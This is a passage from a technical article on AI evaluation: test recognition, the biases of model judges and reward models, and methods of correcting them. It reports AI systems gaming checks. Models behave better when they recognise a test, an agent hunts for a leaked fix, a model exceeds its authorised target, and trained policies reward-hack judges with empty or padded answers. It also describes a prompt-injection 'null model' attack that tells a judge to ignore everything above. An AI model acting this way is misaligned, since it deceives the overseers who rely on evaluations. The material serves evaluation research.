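|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety evaluation with scoring | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a technical tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logs for compliance with policy | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

Refusals of harmful requests rose with the explicit notice in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the rise was significant in 23. Logging alone explains little of this, since mentioning the safety team added 4.6 points to its effect. But the notes with the largest effects also mention safety or policy, which may work as an instruction to be careful. A note that included such an instruction without mentioning a test or a review would help separate its effect from that of being tested or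 reviewed.

Real tests rarely contain such plain signs that they are tests. The four models were also medium-sized and ran with any reasoning mode turned off. Other studies have found smaller effects. Garg and colleagues cite one in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied.

Anthropic tried a more direct measurement on Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity linked to recognising a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the company's findings, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Changing a model's internal activity can have side effects, which may account for some of the increase.

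### Better conduct and greater ability

When a model refuses more harmful requests during a test, its behaviour has changed rather than its ability, but the change can still lead evaluators to claim falsely that a new version is safer. Suppose the old version refuses 60% of harmful requests whether or not it recognises a test, while the new one refuses 60% in ordinary use and 74% when it recognises a test. A recognisable test will show a 14-point gain, even though the refusal rate in ordinary use is unchanged.

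The same doubt applies to a recent result from OpenAI. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement may be real, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the result alongside the evidence on test recognition. METR had warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that if a later model showed much less visible misconduct, it might have learned to evade detection.

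When refusals count as wrong answers, a change in how often a model refuses can look like a change in ability. Suppose two versions of a model each solve 60% of the security tasks they attempt, but the old one refuses 20% of the tasks and the new one refuses 5%. The score rises from 48% to 57% with no change in skill. Reporting refusals separately from failed attempts shows that the gain came from fewer refusals, provided the refused tasks are about as hard as the others.

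Recognising a test can also lead an agent to a leaked answer. In a run that Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce an old bug using the copy of the program installed on its machine. That copy already contained the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the published fix. Blocking access to the published fix protects the score in a case like this, even if the agent still recognises the test.

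## Finding the features that sway a model judge

No answer key or program can mark an essay or a piece of medical advice, so that work usually falls to a judge. If the judge scores a new model higher than the old one, a tester needs to know which features of the answers raised the score. The tester can find out by experimenting on the judge, without training the model again:

1. Keep an answer's content and change one feature, such as its length, layout or tone. Have the judge score both versions. The difference between the scores is the effect of that feature.
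2. Keep the style and damage the content, for example by removing the evidence or adding a false step. Have the judge score both versions. The damaged one should score lower.

Both halves of the test are needed. A judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 passes the first half, because no change of style moves its score. A judge that lowers its score when evidence is missing passes the second half, but it can still be easy to fool if it adds more for bullet points than it takes off for the missing evidence.

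### Sensitivity to style and to substance

Feuer and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, in which altered answers were marked down far more for sarcasm than for a factual error. *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, the August 2026 study of research ideas, tested changes to both style and substance on a larger scale. The researchers took 600 ideas from conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims or removing all hedging. Others changed the substance. A "hollow" version lost its supporting detail but stayed persuasive, a "flawed" version contained a logical weakness, and an "enriched" version gained information.

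Any rewrite changes many words at once, so the researchers compared each restyled version with a plain paraphrase of the same idea:

style bias index = average of |score of restyled version − score of paraphrase|

(The published formula also subtracts the score of an unadorned version from both terms, but this cancels out.) The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better content gets the higher score. The adversarial win rate is the same share for pairs in which the version with poorer content has the more impressive style. Ties count as failures in both. The table gives results for judges that also received a list of papers from the idea's field.

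| Judge | Style bias index | Substance recognition rate | Adversarial win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.48 | 70% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 69% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.42 | 30% | 9% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.08 | 0% | 0% |

OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to review papers, had by far the lowest style bias, but only because it gave nearly every version the same score. A developer who chose a judge by style bias alone would pick OpenReviewer first and Qwen3.5-27B second. Qwen3.5-4B was almost twice as sensitive to style as Qwen3.5-27B but much better at recognising good content.

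Two people checked a sample of the style-only rewrites and found that about 93% kept the substance. This fell to 87.5% for the most heavily hyped version, and in 17.5% of those pairs they thought the scientific quality had changed. The model judges may therefore have been reacting partly to real differences in quality in that version.

### A jump from 5% to 95%

The experiment is most useful when a score looks too good. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes one such case from start to finish. Su wanted to train models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at mathematics and general knowledge, and tried each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 training runs.

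In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and rewarded the ones it marked correct. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the model's HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to 95%. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that were not used in training but were also judged by GPT-4o, rose from about 5% to 95%.

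Su first checked whether the answers that models from the end of training gave to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions contained the reference answer or its main words.

| Model | Judged correct | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

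GPT-4o accepted 47 of the suspect model's 150 answers, but 40 of those 47 did not contain the reference answer. Only 10 of the 150 answers (6.7%) contained it, two fewer than before training. (The post's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but the tables show that it is a share of all answers.) If the text match correctly separates right answers from wrong ones, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers, f, rose from 1 in 138 (under 1%) to 40 in 140 (29%). This is a larger rise than the one from 5% to 30% in the earlier invented example.

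Next, Su had GPT-4o mark the same answers five more times. The SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the answers got the same mark every time. This rules out a fluke in the marking but not bias, because a biased judge can be just as consistent as a fair one.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the suspect model's answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. To test whether the layout affected the marks, Su had GPT-4o, and later GPT-5, add structure to each model's answers without changing the answers themselves. GPT-4o then marked the restructured answers.

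| Test and model | Original (%) | Reformatted by GPT-4o (%) | Reformatted by GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, untrained | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| SimpleQA, mixed rewards | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| SimpleQA, HotpotQA only | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| HotpotQA, untrained | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| HotpotQA, mixed rewards | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA, HotpotQA only | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

When GPT-4o reformatted the other models' answers, their scores rose by roughly 7 to 12 points, so the judge seems to reward layout. But layout can't explain the whole jump, because on SimpleQA the suspect model was 26 points ahead of the untrained one, and reformatting the untrained model's answers closed only 12 points of that gap. Some of the rest may come from the invented context, which is false content rather than formatting.

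The reformatting may also have changed the content of the answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have far more factual knowledge than a small Qwen model and could have inserted a correct answer while adding headings. The larger gains with GPT-5 are consistent with this. A text match on the reformatted answers would test it, but Su does not report one.

The text match misses right answers that are worded differently and accepts wrong answers that mention the right one. It counted more of the untrained model's answers as right than the judge did, so it is probably off by a few points, which is far too little to explain the gap between 31% and 7%. It is more puzzling that the score was about 95% on the training curve but 31.3% in the fixed sample, and Su does not explain the difference.

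After this run, Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su reports that the problem has not returned in many later runs, but does not say how many. Because it appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, its absence since then could be due to chance. If each run still had a 1 in 16 chance of going wrong, it would take 47 runs for the probability of seeing no failures to drop below 5%.

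### Answers with no content

Experimenters can also remove the content entirely instead of only damaging it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) built "null models", which give the same answer to every question, and tested them on three benchmarks that use a GPT-4 model as the judge.

Constant answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. An answer that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions won 76.8% of the time. It contained text that seemed to end the answer, an instruction to ignore everything above, and a fake task with two blank answers. The judge tended to pick the first of the two identical blanks, and Zheng and colleagues arranged the fake labels so that this choice counted as a win for the null model. They then added a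 string of near-nonsense, which they improved by trial and error using GPT-4's verdicts on other prompts.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues developed the attack without using the benchmarks' questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have stopped it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the null model, which gives the same answer to every question, had an unadjusted win rate of 76.9%, and the adjustment for length raised it because the answer was short. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an elaborate answer, and anyone who read it would reject it at once. The null model is more useful as a control, since a judge that gives a constant answer a high score can't support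 a claim about any other model.

Training can produce simpler empty answers without an attacker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only an opening, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these answers correct even though it was given the reference answer.

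They then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content to questions from five datasets. Four were each a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings like those the policy had found. None could be correct, so the acceptance rate directly measures f for such answers.

| Judge | Accepted on average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
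| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge with extra empty answers | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The remedy took little extra work. Another team had already trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on 160,000 marked answers. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answers, cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong, and repeated the training. None of the added sentences matched the ten test answers. Most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary judge training, which cut the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples removed most of the remaining acceptances.

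A judge that rejected everything would also have an acceptance rate of zero, so the repaired judge had to be tested on whether it still recognised right answers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, for example, accepted fewer empty answers than the larger Qwen2.5 models, but its agreement with human markers was a kappa of only 0.10. The repaired judge's kappa was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge without the extra examples.

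Some quicker fixes worked less well. Having Qwen2.5-7B reason first and take a vote among five verdicts raised its acceptance rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. Showing Qwen2.5-72B only the answer and the reference, without the question, cut its rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended questions, however, the same change lowered its rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues did not test phrases that tend to end an answer, such as a claim to have checked the result.

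### Labels that change the verdict

Judges also react to information about an answer that is not part of it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. They added invented labels to the answers in each pair, such as "written recently (in 2025)" for one and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" for the other. They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge chose an answer when it had the favoured label. They also counted how often the judge's written explanation mentioned the label. The table gives the date-label results for five of the judges.

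| Judge | Explanations: shift towards "new" (points) | Mentioned the date | Stories: shift towards "new" (points) | Mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. Labels about the source had smaller effects on most judges. GPT-4o favoured factual explanations labelled as written by an expert over those labelled as of unknown origin by 18 points, and those labelled as written by a human over unknown by 7. All six judges tended to favour older authors. The largest effect of any label was a 74-point shift by Qwen3-235B towards stories by an "educated" author.

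Using such a label is sometimes reasonable. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge that can't verify a claim has some reason to trust an expert. These justifications hardly apply to stories, and the labels were false in any case. A judge that sees which model wrote an answer, or which version is newer, might favour the newer version just because it is newer.

Reading the judge's explanations will not reveal the problem, and it can wrongly suggest a bias. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small and inconsistent effects, no larger than chance could produce with 100 pairs. Yet Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its verdicts on factual explanations, where its choices shifted by only 3 points. Swapping the labels is a much better test than asking the judge for its reasons.

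### When the judge wrote one of the answers

Judges often prefer their own answers to those of other models, even when the answers are unlabeled. This may be bias, or a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations with questions that have known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

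On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of all comparisons. When exactly one answer was right and it chose its own, its own was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 100 comparisons, and the model's own is right in 95 of them. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, it is correct in 95 of the 99 cases where it chooses its own answer, but wrong in 80% of the cases where its own answer is wrong.

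Even those failures may not be favouritism, because a model that made a mistake may be just as likely to prefer another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the judge favoured its own losing answer more than the other model's. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 judges on open-ended prompts, where a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse.

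| Size of judge | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

Larger judges look less biased than small ones without the control, but with it the small judges show no self-preference, and self-preference grows with size from 7 billion parameters upwards. Some of this measured self-preference may still reflect answer quality, because the control matches answers only on having lost, and a large model's losing answers may be better than the losing answers that replaced them.

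When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with this control, about half of the results lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertain judges, but its abstract applies the same figure to the results that stayed significant, so the exact share is unclear. Chen and colleagues report that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this with their control.

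A judge's fixed preference for its own answers matters little when the judge is neither the old model nor the new one. But that preference can create a false gain if training makes the new model write more like the judge.

### Searching for unknown biases

Newer judges are less susceptible to known biases than older ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 of these biases and reported an overall susceptibility of 35% for GPT-3.5, 12% for DeepSeek-R1 and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But such a test covers only the features that someone thought to include.

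Researchers can consider more features by starting with a long list and inferring which ones matter. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all of them rated the same plan as more specific. The judges differed in how much weight they gave each attribute. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

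Those weights come from correlations, so if detailed answers also tend to be long, the weight on detail may reflect an effect of length. Only the rewriting experiment can separate the two. The judges also agreed much less about factual accuracy, at 64%, so different priorities don't explain all of their disagreements.

Two teams published automated searches in February 2026 that do not depend on a fixed list. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, studied Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a major ranking of reward models. Their search works in rounds:

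1. A language model reads answers with their rewards and suggests features that may raise the reward.
2. Another model adds each feature to some answers and removes it from others, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge each pair. The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and Claude likes least.
4. A language model proposes variations on the survivors, and the next round begins.

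The search produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them held up on new prompts with three different rewriting models. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, which was found by following up a typing error in one of the sampled answers. The search went from spelling mistakes to repeated words, both of which lowered the reward, and then to extra spacing, which raised it. More worryingly, when questions were about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher rewards to answers with a made-up quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues therefore tried adding other plausible false details, which raised the reward by 2.5 points on average. Claude preferred the versions with false details only 16% of the time.

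Since Claude stands in for human opinion, the search can't find a bias that Claude shares. Some of the 10 confirmed "biases" are also debatable, such as suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory. The search succeeded in only seven of the 20 topics. In a separate test with planted biases, it worked best on features that appeared in some of the sampled answers but not in nearly all or nearly none.

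In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for biases in seven small judges. A larger model rewrote the worse answer in each pair to include a suspected feature, then looked for signs of other biases in the judge's mistakes and its explanations of them. They reported between 14 and 48 biases per judge, including a preference for novelty. The features raised the judges' error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points on a benchmark of about 620 pairs.

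These counts are probably too high. Lai and colleagues accepted a feature if it raised the error rate at all, and a harmless rewrite could do that by chance nearly half the time. The 6.9-point average is inflated too, because it includes only features that passed this test. Rises as large as the 10.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to attribute to chance, but length may explain part of them. In a check on another dataset, the rewritten answers raised the error rate of two judges by about 21 points, but by only 2 after the researchers cut the answers to their original length. Cutting an answer may also remove the feature, so this doesn't show that length was the whole cause.

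The biases carried over to stronger judges. Lai and colleagues used ten biases they had found in the smallest model to build a harder benchmark. On it, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 20.4% of the time. The benchmark contains only pairs that another judge had already gotten wrong in both orders, so GPT-4o would not make mistakes this often on ordinary answers.

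A feature can sway an evaluator without affecting training, because the policy may never produce it. Few models would put three spaces between words often enough for training to reinforce the habit. A tester with a list of confirmed features can count how often each one appears in the old and new models' answers. If one has become much more common, the tester can remove it from the new answers, change nothing else, and have the judge score them again to see how much of the gain remains.

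## Correcting a biased judge or reward model

A tester who knows that a judge favours some feature can correct either the scores or the evaluator itself. To correct the scores, the tester leaves the judge unchanged and estimates what score it would have given without the feature. This takes little effort and works on existing results, but a model that has learned to pad its answers will go on padding them. Correcting the evaluator before anyone trains a model against it can change what the model learns, though not always in the way the developer intended.

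### Taking length out of a win rate

AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this score depends heavily on answer length. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

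Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from three terms:

log-odds of a win = model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction

The model term measures how good the tested model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how much the model's wins depend on writing more than the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, the tester sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win probabilities to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were always the same length.

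Suppose an old version of a model writes answers as long as the baseline's and has a model term of −0.4, which gives a win rate of 40%. The new version has a model term of −0.2, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.8, length adds 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, so the log-odds are 0.41 and the win rate is 60%. Without the length term, the win rate is 45%. The reported gain was 20 points, but only 5 of them remain at equal length. (The example ignores the instruction term.)

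With the correction, the baseline model's scores under the three prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Open models trained on preferences lost the most, as would be expected if that training had taught them to exploit the judge's bias toward long answers. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

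### Style terms in a ranking of human votes

People also favour long and formatted answers, so Chatbot Arena needed a similar correction. Its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns two reward-model scores into a probability of preference. Each model has a strength β, and the log-odds that A beats B are β(A) − β(B). LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four style terms:

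log-odds that A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z values compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each is calculated as (A − B) / (A + B) and then normalised. Before normalisation, 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The regression estimates the β and γ values together from the votes. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while the others were between 0.019 and 0.031. At 0.249, a lead of one normalised unit in length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%.

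| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Moves of one or two places deserve little attention. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of the votes can change Chatbot Arena's leader. Grok-2 mini's fall of 12 places deserves more attention.

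### What the adjustment assumes

Both regressions treat the controlled features as having no value of their own, which is often wrong. A model that writes out its reasoning may give answers that are both longer and better, and the regression will then attribute some of the improvement to length. Only a rewriting experiment can show whether the extra words helped.

They also assume that no unmeasured feature lies behind the measured ones. In LMSYS's regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when length was left out and 0.031 when it was included, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. Any feature still missing could distort the remaining coefficients in the same way. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), from the arena's team, added emojis and emotional tone to the measured features, and the ranking changed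 again. Grok 3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

An adjustment also gives developers something new to exploit. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the model now lost only when its answers were brief, the regression predicted that it would do well at equal length. The adjustment raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ brought this down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. The constant "null model" answer also gained from the length adjustment. A report should therefore give the raw score beside the adjusted one.

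### How few examples it takes to bias a reward model

Developers who want to prevent the bias might start with the preference data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how clean those data have to be. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from a set of preference pairs, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had one of these formats and the other was the same answer without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs that differed only in format, where an unbiased model should choose the formatted answer about half the time.

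| Biased pairs added | Chose bold text (%) | Chose lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, and about 100 were enough to produce a clear preference for lists. Language models trained against the biased reward models then used more bold text and lists. Methods that kept scoring the language model's latest answers increased this formatting more than training once on a fixed set did. Even the reward model trained without the added pairs led the language model to use more formatting.

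Deleting formatted examples has a cost as well. In an ordinary version of the dataset, it meant throwing away 57% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. The two together have to predict the preferences in the training data, while an extra penalty discourages any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The developer then discards the formatting score. (The paper says at one point that it keeps that score, which must be a slip.)

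| Reward model | Chose bold text (%) | Chose lists (%) | Accuracy, harder chat (%) | Accuracy, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| Formatted examples deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 64.4 | 81.4 |
| Separate formatting score | 50.5 | 53.0 | 72.8 | 89.7 |

This works for features that a program can count. It is much harder to count flattery.

### Removable and resistant biases

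Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a way to correct a reward model without retraining it. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before computing the score. They averaged h over answers with a feature, such as extra length, and over similar answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p. Subtracting (p · h)p from each answer's h removes its component along p, and the model computes the score from what remains.

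They tested the correction on five reward models and grouped the biases by how well it worked. It mostly corrected the biases related to length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. In DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. All five models preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced both faults in every model. Average accuracy on the benchmark barely changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. However, the formal test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

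Sycophancy was resistant to correction. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without other drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. They also class a preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant. The correlation between reward and style was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

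Even when a bias can be removed, the correction must be the right strength. One test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for "high", "medium" or "low" stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Some newer reward models were also overcorrected for length before Fein and colleagues modified them. The models' developers had curated the training data to discourage padding, and the models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

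### How removing one feature strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that even if a correction completely removes the reward's dependence on length, training may reinforce another flaw more strongly, because features of answers tend to occur together.

Take a reward that adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weights, each measured in standard deviations. In the untrained policy's answers, longer answers are less confident (a correlation of −0.5), because hedging takes words, and somewhat better (+0.3), because explanations do too. Confidence and quality are unrelated. Training favours high-scoring answers, so it raises any feature that tends to accompany a high score. For normally distributed features and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the average of feature j moves by

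(w₁ρ₁ⱼ + w₂ρ₂ⱼ + w₃ρ₃ⱼ) / b

where w is a feature's weight in the reward, ρ is its correlation with feature j, and b is the strength of the penalty, here 1.

| Change during training | Length rewarded | Length removed from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Quality | +1.3 | +1.0 |

Confidence rises twice as much, even though its weight is unchanged, because the reward for length had been limiting it by favoring long answers, which contain more hedging. Quality rises less because the reward for length had also been encouraging explanations.

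An audit can miss all of this. If the developer checks the corrected reward on a set of answers in which the three features happen to be uncorrelated, its dependence on length is zero and its dependence on the others is unchanged, which looks like a perfect repair. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version. They keep the reward model, the correction and the audit answers fixed, vary only the policy, and get outcomes that range from a clean success to a loss of quality. No score computed from the audit answers alone can tell these outcomes apart, even if it includes each answer's true quality. (The proof counts any change in another unwanted feature as a side effect, and in its examples that feature falls. Reversing the sign of one correlation makes it rise, and the argument still works.)

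### The length penalty

They also trained Llama 3.2 3B for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. They tested three penalty sizes, with four runs of each.

| | Untrained | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA, open factual questions (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
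| MMLU, multiple choice (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one (%) | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. But the model trained with the largest penalty scored 15 points lower on the open questions, while its stated confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty did not cause this damage, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

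The loss of accuracy is better established than the explanation for it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly check whether the policy was getting its reward by sounding confident, and a length penalty might harm factual answers in some other way. The runs used only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the accuracy of 41% has a confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

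Earlier corrections by other researchers showed a related failure. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 answers. Across all prompts, the mean absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the only ones best-of-N compares, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The linear removal method lowered this within-prompt correlation to 0.04. It also improved the length-controlled win rate with four of the five reward models, but worsened it with the fifth. Fein and Lamparth led both papers, so they were comparing their own method with a competitor's.

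None of the 30 published corrections reviewed included the evidence needed to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Twelve reported that the trained policy had improved, but not whether its other features had changed.

### Simpler prompts, more judges and reference answers

Some remedies don't target a specific feature. Su's five-line grading prompt is the simplest, though its success may have been luck. Asking the judge to score separate qualities may also help. In UltraFeedback, which averaged GPT-4's scores for honesty, truthfulness and two other qualities, 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of rejected ones had bold text. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave one overall preference, the figures were 43% and 17%. However, the two datasets contain different prompts and answers, and a reward model built on separate qualities still chose bold text 98% of the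 time in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

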